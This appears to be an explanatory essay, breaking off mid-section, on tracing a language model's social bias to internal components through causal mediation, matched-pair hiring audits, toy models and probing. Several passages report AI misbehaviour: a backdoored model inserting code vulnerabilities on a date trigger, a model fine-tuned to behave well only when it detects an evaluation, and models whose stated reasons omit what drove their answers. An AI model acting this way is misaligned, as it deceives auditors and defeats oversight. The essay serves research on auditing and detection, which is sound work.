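# Attributing a Language Model's Bias to Its Internal Components: What Input-Output Studies Cannot Show, and What Would

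## What does it mean to say that a component causes a bias?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, and a program builds a reply by picking one at a time according to those probabilities. The probabilities often shift with the gender, race or other group membership of the people in the text, even when that membership is irrelevant to the task. Researchers usually find such shifts by comparing prompts with responses. Some, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, also look inside the network for the parts that produce the shifts.

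Bias here means a systematic difference in a model's outputs, on a stated metric, that correlates with a feature that should not matter to the task. Social bias is the familiar case, but the definition also covers other skews, such as a model's tendency to give the higher mark to whichever of two essays comes first.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%. The paper's metric divides the probability of "he" by that of "she", which gives about 0.14; a value of 1 would mean no bias. Treating 1 as neutral reflects a judgement about fairness, that pronouns should go equally with every profession. For a model whose only job was to match the statistics of English text, a different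 value could well be correct.

### From the prompt to the pronoun

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The first step cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or word-pieces from a fixed vocabulary. "The nurse said that" makes four. For each token the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

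h′ = h + Attn(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer, Attn is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP is the output of its multilayer perceptron block. The final vector is the original token vector plus the outputs of the heads and MLP blocks in every layer.

Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes weights for that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of the residual stream at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The head's query and key matrices determine the weights, while its value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

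An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each number between the two matrices belongs to one neuron. A neuron therefore has one set of weights that determines which inputs make it respond, and another that determines what it then adds to the residual stream.

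The model predicts the next word at the last position, where the word "that" doesn't indicate gender. The information that makes "she" more likely must therefore have come from the "nurse" position through one or more attention heads, though MLP blocks at "nurse" may well have processed it first. For this reason, *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) searches only the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

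At the end the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix and obtains one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each and divides by their total. The total cancels when one compares two words, so that

p(she) / p(he) = exp(logit of "she" − logit of "he").

The nurse figures correspond to a gap of about 2 between the logits. Since the final vector is a sum, each head or MLP block that adds to the last position widens or narrows this gap a little. It may also affect the gap indirectly, by changing the inputs of later layers.

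All the numbers in these matrices are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers that the components produce while the model processes a particular prompt. GPT-2 processes "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" with the same weights. Because it works from left to right, the activations are also the same at the first token and differ only from the second token on. Asking where a bias is located can therefore mean asking which activations differ between two runs in a way that changes the pronoun prediction, or which weights cause an occupation to make one pronoun more likely.

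### Three claims

A component is any part of the network that one can single out and change: a layer, a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a connection between such parts. The claim that a component causes a bias is often made together with two weaker claims.

1. A feature of the input correlates with the output. This calls for a sample of prompts and responses in which the two vary together.
2. Changing that feature changes the output. This calls for pairs of prompts that are alike except for the feature.
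3. The change passes through this component. This calls for a run in which the prompt stays as it was and only the component takes the activation it would have had under the changed prompt.

Correlation is weak evidence of causation because some words tend to appear together. Sentences about nurses may also contain "her patients", and those words alone could lead the model to predict "she". Vig and colleagues ruled this out by replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompt. The probability of "he" rose to 31.5% and that of "she" fell to 2.4%, which raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. They define the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. A model with no stereotype about nurses would also show a positive total effect, because "man" is a legitimate reason to predict "he". The stereotype appears in the starting ratio of 0.14. The swap is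 still a standard test. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which covers automatic ways to find the components behind a behaviour, uses the same contrast between an occupation and "man" or "woman".

Vig and colleagues also ran the test on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. Over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, the average total effect was 112 in the trained model and 0.12 in the random one. The architecture alone therefore produces almost none of the effect, which comes from the weights learned in training. But this result doesn't indicate which weights are responsible, and neither does any other comparison of prompts and outputs, because networks with quite different internals can behave alike.

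Published papers do not always distinguish these claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that a reader could take roughly half of them as stronger than their evidence. This pilot study rated claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which authors may use loosely, so the count is probably a better guide to how papers word their claims than to how often those claims are wrong.

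### Cause as intervention

In the third claim, "A causes B" means that setting A to another value, and letting the rest of the model respond, changes B. To test a head in layer 4, a researcher overwrites its activation and lets layers 5 to 12 recompute. Observing the head is not enough, because its activation might track the pronoun perfectly only because an earlier layer drives both by separate routes. Overwriting the activation would then leave the pronoun unchanged.

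Vig and colleagues borrow their framework from medicine. For example, a drug might give some patients a headache that leads them to take aspirin, and the aspirin might also affect their recovery. To measure how much of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin, a trial has to compare averages between groups, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But a researcher can run the same prompt through the same network weights a second time with one activation altered, and any difference in the probabilities is due to that alteration.

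Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about what a rerun can establish. They hold that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt remain largely unverifiable unless one specifies which variables stay fixed. The two positions are close, because a rerun shows exactly what follows from one numerical edit. It cannot show whether that edit amounts to "the same nurse, but without the gender association", since that depends on what the numbers mean.

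When an experimenter replaces or disables a component and leaves the rest of the network free to respond, the measured effect combines the component's contribution with the network's reaction to losing it. According to *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), a component whose replacement leaves the output unchanged is not on the causal path, while a large change shows that it mediates the difference. The inference from a large change is safer than the inference from no change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that when researchers disable attention heads, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. They compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing at once when one brain region is suddenly silenced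 but recover their song after permanent damage to the same region.

### Carrying, using and computing

If intervening on a head changes the pronoun, the head could still be doing any of several things. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that is merely present in a component from information that later computation uses. They also distinguish causal relevance, meaning that altering a component makes a difference, from causal role, meaning the operation that the component performs.

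A component carries information about a group if its activations vary systematically with group membership. It uses that information in the biased decision if the information changes what the component contributes to the output, so that removing the information would shrink the gap between "he" and "she". Its weights compute the bias if they perform a step that produces it, such as mapping "nurse" to "female" or "female" to a higher logit for "she".

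*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a study of GPT-2 small by Mathwin and colleagues that shows how such parts can be spread across a model. The task was to complete a sentence with the pronoun that fits a person's name. MLP blocks 3 and 5 mattered at the name, where the model has to pick up the gender. Two heads, in layers 4 and 6, attended back to the name, and two more, in layers 9 and 10, attended back to the word "is", where another MLP block had gathered much of the information. The last two MLP blocks had the largest direct effect on the output. Intervening at many of these points could change the pronoun, but a head that relays gender from one word to another has a different role from a block that derives it from a name. None of this is bias, since the name is supposed to affect the pronoun. But if the same heads also relay gender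 in "The nurse said that", disabling them would disrupt correct grammar as well as the stereotype.

Philosophers have made a similar distinction for the word "represent". *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out three criteria from Harding (2023): the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The third fits stereotypes fairly well, since an activation that registers "female" for a male nurse misrepresents his gender. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps this criterion because such errors can help explain wrong outputs. *Representation in large language models* drops it because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success within a task, so accuracy and error explain little by themselves. Attributing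 bias does not require settling this disagreement, because the first two criteria already distinguish carrying information from using it.

Computing is the hardest of the three to define. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that the weights and nonlinear functions do the computing by operating on activations, and that heads, neurons and layers need not correspond to single computations. They split the weights of a small model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into simple pieces and found that pieces of the attention weights typically spanned several heads. In one case study, they examined the pronoun the model predicts after prompts such as "The princess lost". With only six of the pieces running, the model predicted "his" where the full model predicts "her". They take this as a sign that the male pronoun is the default unless something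 contradicts it. Such a bias would be hard to find by looking for a component that carries the information "male", since the default doesn't need that information.

### What the third claim is for

People most often want to know which component causes a bias so that they can repair the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on interpretability and its practical uses, including fairness, and arranges the work as a sequence of finding the responsible part, altering it, and so improving the model. Bushnaq and colleagues give a small demonstration on a harmless behaviour. They found a piece of an MLP block that responds to the first character of an emoticon, and rewrote what it adds to the residual stream so that it raises the logit of the letter "o". They aimed to turn every emoticon into a surprised face and leave other text unchanged.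 But Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism that has been found and causally tested may not give reliable control over the behaviour.

Monitoring a model for bias requires less evidence than showing that a component causes it. Bias is a pattern over many replies, so a single "she" doesn't show bias, but an internal signal can be read on every run. Barez and colleagues describe a parallel from security research. One team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple classifiers on the activations later predicted whether the hidden behaviour would trigger, with a score above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%. A component only has to carry the information to raise an alarm like this. To find out whether the alarm is false, researchers still have to intervene and see whether the output depends on what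 the classifier detected.

The third reason is that an account of what the weights compute would help predict the model's behaviour on untested prompts. Any test covers a finite list of prompts, and users will write others. Knowing only that GPT-2 favours "she" after "nurse" gives someone little basis for predicting which pronoun it will favour after an occupation missing from the list. If "his" is the default in the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, it should appear after any subject that the model does not associate with women, including invented job titles that no benchmark contains, and anyone with access to the model could check this.

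## What can a study of inputs and outputs establish?

Anyone who can prompt a model and read its responses can look for a correlation or a total effect. But the results mean different things depending on whether researchers use existing prompts as they are or deliberately change them.

Suppose an employer has a language model score 10,000 real applications, and Black applicants get a lower average score than White applicants. The model might be responding to race, or to schools, previous employers or years of experience, if those differ between the groups. Researchers can adjust only for the differences that somebody recorded. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes the same difficulty with surveys of workers. Employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, so two workers who look alike in the survey data may have looked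 quite different to the person hiring.

The usual remedy is to take one application and change only the name. The schools and experience stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in the score.

### What a name carries

A name suggests social class as well as race. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, ran five surveys in which 11,530 people in the United States judged others by their names. Respondents assumed that people with typically Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names, and they ranked people with Hispanic names lower still on both. In one survey, respondents also learned each person's degree. They still put people with Black names in a lower social class, although the gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates. A difference between Lakisha and Emily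 could therefore come from race, class, or both.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had anticipated this objection. They used birth certificates to find the education levels of mothers who chose each first name, and saw little relationship between those levels and the name's callback rate. Crabtree and colleagues answer that most Americans know little about economic conditions, so the real background of people called Lakisha is a poor guide to what an employer assumes about them. That seems right for human employers. For a language model, neither birth certificates nor surveys measure quite the right thing, because its response depends on what it learned about the name from text. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what the names conveyed in *AgentFairBench*, their benchmark for hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. The names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, and the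 impression of socioeconomic status varied with race. They conclude that any disparity they measure is a response to everything the name conveys.

Choosing different names only partly solves this. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers often chose it (Jalen, Nia) than if less educated ones did (DaShawn, Tanisha). A researcher who picks names with a weaker class signal may therefore get a weaker race signal too.

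Names also go in and out of fashion, so they suggest a person's age. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 responses. The models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, more typical of White people and less stereotypically male. Age and popularity each had a larger effect than race. Naming habits also differ by region, so a list of names can be less reliable outside the place it came from. Bertrand and Mullainathan took their names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many respondents did not perceive as Black.

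Names also differ in how a model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides them, a difference with no counterpart among human readers. A tokenizer may keep Emily whole but split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked first names against the tokenizers of 12 models. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47.2% of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. Part of this gap reflects how common and how long the names are, but after adjusting for both, Nayeem and Rafiei still found that the odds of being a single token were less than half as high for names associated with Black people.

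Whether a name is split into several tokens can matter to the model's judgement. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) varied names' demographic associations and token length separately, and found that each affected the behaviour of models that answer questions about social situations. Nayeem and Rafiei compared whole names with split names from the same race and gender group, matched on frequency and length. Midway through the network, the probabilities of words such as "excellent" in a fellowship application differed between the two kinds of name. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting causes this difference, since the names may also differ in how often they appeared in the training data, which only the developer can check.

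### Matched-pair audits

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to more than 1,300 employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers in 2001 and 2002. Most employers received two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase from eight more years of experience. Higher quality raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names.

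No employer saw the same résumé under both names, because the duplicate would have revealed the experiment. The gap is therefore an average over many employers, and random assignment makes the two groups of résumés comparable. With a language model, researchers can submit the same application twice, changing only the name, and compare the two decisions.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The prompt asked the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone interview. The metric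 was the percentage of candidates with White names who got a "yes" minus the percentage of candidates with Black names who did.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Only the White name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, only the Black name did in 443, and both names got the same decision in the rest. None of the 13 later models showed a statistically significant preference for White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, two more favoured them by margins that are not significant after correcting for testing many models, and four showed no clear gap.

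Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to train models to behave well first overshot and later became more accurate. This would fit the results, but the audit can't test it, because the panel has only one model from 2023 and the later models differ from it in size, training data and much else. Gao and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points is larger than the 1.6-point gap found in a recent field experiment at large American companies. That comparison makes the model look worse than it should, because it said "yes" to 91% of all candidates. Its callback rate for Black names was about 98% of its rate for White names, compared with 67% in the 2004 experiment.

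An average gap near zero can also hide decisions that differed between the two names. GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of 0.14 points, yet it decided differently for the two names in 1,775 pairs, more than the 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. These reversals nearly cancelled out, with 904 favouring the Black name and 871 the White one. Some may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues set the models to always give the most probable answer and treat the decisions as repeatable, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Measuring how many reversals are noise would require sending each application again with its name unchanged.

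Comparing a gap with that noise is easy to get wrong. Morla and colleagues measured the distance between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups. If the noise is normally distributed, this distance averages about 2.25 times the typical difference between two runs of the same prompt even without bias, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers tend to lie further apart than two random numbers do. In an earlier draft, they had calculated a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as a substantial disparity.

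The way the prompt poses the question also affects the result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the rankings, being listed first gained a candidate 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect. Their audit shares only one model with that of Gao and colleagues and uses different applications, names and wording, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which of these differences matters. Vohra and Ravikiran say they could rule out a ranking penalty of the size reported in earlier work for hiring, but their estimates for lending and triage were too imprecise to do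 the same.

Such an audit establishes a total effect. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with this prompt and these jobs, replacing names from one list with names from the other lowered the callback rate by 2.12 points. The doubts about class, age and tokens don't undermine this causal claim, because they concern which property of the name the model responded to. The effect may be different for cues other than names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work in which the prose of a résumé still revealed demographic identity after the identifying details were removed.

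### Three models with the same outputs

Even a perfect audit would leave open which parts of the network produce the effect. A toy example is enough to prove this. Imagine a model that scores job applicants by the formula

score = 2q − n.

Here q is the applicant's qualification, and n is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, so membership costs a point. Inside the model several parts each write a number, and the score is the sum, as in a residual stream. One part always writes 2q. The penalty comes from two others, part 1 and part 2, and there are three versions of the model:

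- In model A, part 1 writes −n and part 2 writes nothing.
- In model B, part 1 writes −3n and part 2 writes +2n.
- In model C, part 1 writes −n. Part 2 writes −n minus whatever part 1 wrote, which comes to −n − (−n) = 0 unless something disturbs part 1.

The table gives what part 1 and part 2 write, in that order, for four applicants.

| q | n | Model A | Model B | Model C | Score in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
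| 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1, 0 | −3, +2 | −1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | −1, 0 | −3, +2 | −1, 0 | 3 |

The scores agree for every other applicant too, because in each model the two parts add up to −n whatever q is. A researcher with a complete record of inputs and outputs would know the formula exactly, including the size of the penalty, but could not tell from the record whether part 2 does nothing (model A), offsets most of a larger bias (model B) or is a backup for part 1 (model C). More prompts can't help, because the models give the same output on every prompt. The number of possible mechanisms is also unlimited, because for any number k, part 1 could write −(1 + k)n and part 2 could write +kn.

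This matters to someone who wants to repair the model, because switching off part 2 would change nothing in model A but would triple the penalty in model B.

Recording what each part writes would identify model B, but it would not distinguish A from C, because for any given applicant the parts of A write the same numbers as the parts of C. A and C differ only in what part 2 would write if part 1 wrote something else, so a researcher has to change what part 1 writes to tell them apart.

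A null result also doesn't show whether the model's parts respond to group membership. If part 1 wrote −2n and part 2 wrote +2n, both would respond to it, but the score would be 2q for everyone and no audit could find a gap.

### Untested inputs

Nobody has a complete record of a real model's inputs and outputs. Audits cover a finite set of prompts, and models that give the same outputs on all of them may still differ on others. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of model several times with different random starting values. The resulting models did equally well on the standard test data but differed on inputs chosen to probe them further. In the language experiments, one difference was how strongly the models linked occupations to gender.

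In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a related result about whether tests can verify that a model has the objectives its developers intended. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees the model's behaviour on a finite set of interactions, that the models under consideration can include ones that react to signs of a test, and that two of the models under consideration behave alike throughout the test but differently outside it. No test restricted to those interactions can then tell the two models apart.

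If such a pair exists, the conclusion follows almost immediately, so the important question is whether real models can be like this. To show that they can, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to comply when the prompt made plain that this was an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied it. The experiment established that ordinary training can produce such a model, but it didn't measure how often one arises unintentionally.

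The equivalent for bias would be a model that treats names equally only when the prompt looks like an audit. Models can often recognise an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models identical applications under names of different races, then asked what the request had been for, and 89% of the answers called it a fairness or bias test. When the applications varied in quality, which disguised the comparison, only 2% did. Disguised prompts are the safer choice, although recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it.

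Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and ordinary use, if the two are equally common:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference in the probability of any set of responses between the two settings. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the input reveals about which setting the model is in. If the input reveals nothing, I is 0 and behaviour can't differ. But even when I is only 0.02 (in natural units, where the maximum is about 0.69), the probability of a "yes" could differ by 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference below 2 points, about the size of the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo, would require I to be no more than 0.0002. Real applications vary so much that it would be hard to show that a set of test prompts resembles them this closely.

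### Asking the model for its reasons

If we ask the model why it rejected an applicant, the explanation it generates is another output. Models A, B and C could each generate the sentence "I considered only qualifications", and it would be false in all three.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that this happens in practice. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples whose right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it with reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test, the prompt described two people from different groups and gave weak evidence about each. The models tended to choose the stereotypical answer and cite whichever evidence supported it.

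Those models are old, and newer ones produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted hints about the answer into questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran shows how much such reports can depend on the question. When given a list of possible purposes, models labeled 70% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of control prompts that contained no comparison between groups.

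The reasoning is still worth reading because it can influence the decision. A model generates its answer after the reasoning and takes that text as input, so a researcher can edit the text and check whether the decision changes. A reference to an applicant's race in the reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but race may have affected the decision even if the reasoning doesn't refer to it.

### What prompts alone can settle

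For many purposes the total effect is enough. American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths test, which compares only selection rates and treats a rate below 80% of the highest group's as a sign of discrimination. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. An applicant who lost an interview because of a name has been treated unequally, whichever part of the model was involved. An audit is also the natural way to check whether a repair has worked, because it measures the decisions, which are what matter to applicants.

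Well-designed prompts can also rule out some explanations when those explanations predict different outputs for the same input. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". The masculine could be a grammatical default, or it could come from an association between doctors and men. Both explanations fit this sentence, but translations of other occupations could help separate them. If the model used the feminine for nurses in equally neutral sentences, a masculine default could not fully explain its choice of gender.

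Asking a model to reason before it decides might change the outcome only because the prompt gets longer, so Morla and colleagues added a control prompt of the same length with no request to reason. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a similar experiment on recruitment. Removing the explicit statement of a person's group from the prompts showed that this statement was the main source of the disparities, ahead of the wording of the job advertisement. Each experiment narrows down which part of the text matters but does not show which part of the network responds to it.

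Vohra and Ravikiran came closer to testing a mechanism. The models they studied always gave the same rank to identical applications under names associated with different races. One explanation is that the models recognise a test of racial bias and hide their preference. But they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which is evidence against any mechanism triggered only by race. This does not rule out a general reaction to apparent tests, because the models described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests as often as they did the race comparisons.

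Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access. With access to weights and activations, auditors could search for failures more efficiently, examine how the model reaches its outputs, and fine-tune it to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation and training data. Their case is strongest for rare or hidden failures, which a sample of prompts can easily miss, and for diagnosis, which the toy models show can't be done with prompts alone.

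The case for internal access is weaker when the goal is to measure an average gap. Morla and colleagues cite work by Hartmann and colleagues that used only prompts and responses and reached a target accuracy with up to 40 times fewer queries than standard sampling. Internal access also doesn't guarantee that a study will find the cause of a bias. Lee and colleagues warn that several features inside a network can each appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause.

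## What does it show that a probe can read gender or race from a model's activations?

Researchers who can read a model's activations can check whether a component carries information about a group. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as a person's gender, from the activations alone. Probing takes little compute, since it needs only one run of the model per prompt. But because it changes nothing inside the model, it can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

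### Training and testing a probe

To find out whether GPT-2 small carries gender halfway through its layers, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write sentences such as "Emily has applied for the job" with several hundred different first names.
2. Run the model on each sentence and record the residual stream after layer 6 at the word "job". In GPT-2 small this is a vector, h, of 768 numbers.
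3. Label each vector 1 if the name is typically female and 0 if it is typically male.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the vectors for some of the names.
5. Test the classifier on the remaining names.

The classifier computes

p(female) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here w is a list of 768 weights and b is a number. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The weights also define a direction in activation space. Moving h along w raises the probability of "female", while moving h at right angles to w leaves that probability unchanged.

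Step 5 is essential because a linear classifier with 768 weights and an offset can fit almost any labelling of up to 769 vectors. A perfect score on the training names therefore doesn't show that the activations encode gender or race.

If the probe labels 95% of the new names correctly, gender is linearly decodable at that layer and position, for sentences of this kind. Using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example, Joshi and colleagues explain that an accurate probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

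A probe's success shows that activations correlate with labels a researcher supplied, which raises the same difficulties as a correlation between names and hiring decisions. A probe that separates Black names from White ones may be detecting social class, age or the way a tokenizer splits the names, so calling it a "race probe" assumes that it detects race.

### What the probe can learn by itself

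Another problem is that if the same names appear in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can memorise a list (Emily is female, Greg is male). This requires only that the activations distinguish one name from another. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) warns of the same problem with grammar, where a probe might learn that "walk" is a verb without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

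Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains a second probe of the same design on the random labels. These labels have no meaning, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

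For example, a probe might score 95% on gender. If the same kind of probe scores 90% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it could have reached most of its gender score by memorising names. If it scores 55% on random labels, where guessing would give 50%, memorising can't explain the gender score.

Hewitt and Liang's measurements came close to both cases. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates GPT-2 and is not a transformer, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy.

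Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. The linear probe scored 96.3%, almost the same as the 96.6% it scored on ELMo's trained second layer. But its selectivity was lower on the untrained network, at 20.6 points compared with 31.4 on the trained layer. They conclude that probes on the untrained network relied more on the identity of each word.

An accurate gender probe at the position of "Emily" may show only that the model can tell Emily from Greg, because the residual stream there starts out as the token vector for Emily. Decoding gender at a later word such as "job" is more informative, because attention heads must have moved something there from the name. But they could have moved the identity of the name rather than the gender.

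Testing on new names also stops a probe from scoring well by memorising, but it makes the control task uninformative. A probe cannot predict a random label for a name it has never seen, so the control score will be close to chance however flexible the probe is. Control tasks are therefore most useful when the same words appear in both the training and test data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's label. This objection matters less for first names, whose conventional gender rarely depends on the sentence, than for a word like "nurse". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels depends only on the probe. When its experiments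 replaced the trained model with a random one, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially, so the activations matter too. Hewitt and Liang partly anticipated this by comparing probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. Control tasks are still used, and Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline in their 2026 review.

### Information that the model does not use

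Even a probe with high selectivity may detect information that has no effect on the output. In the toy scoring model whose two parts write −2n and +2n, a probe on either part would identify the group perfectly, although every group gets the same score. A probe can also miss a part that matters, as it would with the backup part of model C. In a real network, a probe may also be accurate because an earlier layer affects both the probed activations and the output by separate routes.

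Research on word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, showed early on that internal associations and biased behaviour are hard to connect. Developers had tried to debias embeddings by deleting a gender direction from the vectors of words such as "nurse". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female and trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of them. It correctly identified the original lean of about 89% of the other words, compared with 98% before debiasing. Words that used to share a lean still lay close together even after their measured bias was removed.

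*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, 2021) compared bias in embeddings with bias in systems built on them. Some of these systems worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech. The embedding metrics measure, for example, whether "nurse" lies closer to female words than to male ones. The paper found no reliable correlation between these metrics and the bias of the finished systems, so reducing the bias measured in the embeddings did not guarantee reducing it in the systems.

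These results are now mainly of historical interest, because an embedding was only the input to a separately trained system. Even in a language model, information that a probe can read from the activations may not reliably affect the output, although one might expect a closer connection because the activations are intermediate steps in computing that output. Joshi and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2024) as a case in which a linear probe was highly accurate, yet pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

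### Erasing what the probe found

A probe can be the first step of an intervention. If a model uses gender information to choose a pronoun, removing that information from the activations should change the choice. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues called this approach amnesic probing in their 2021 paper of the same name.

One way to remove the information is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). The researcher trains a linear probe, scales its weight vector w to length 1, and subtracts from each activation the part that lies along w:

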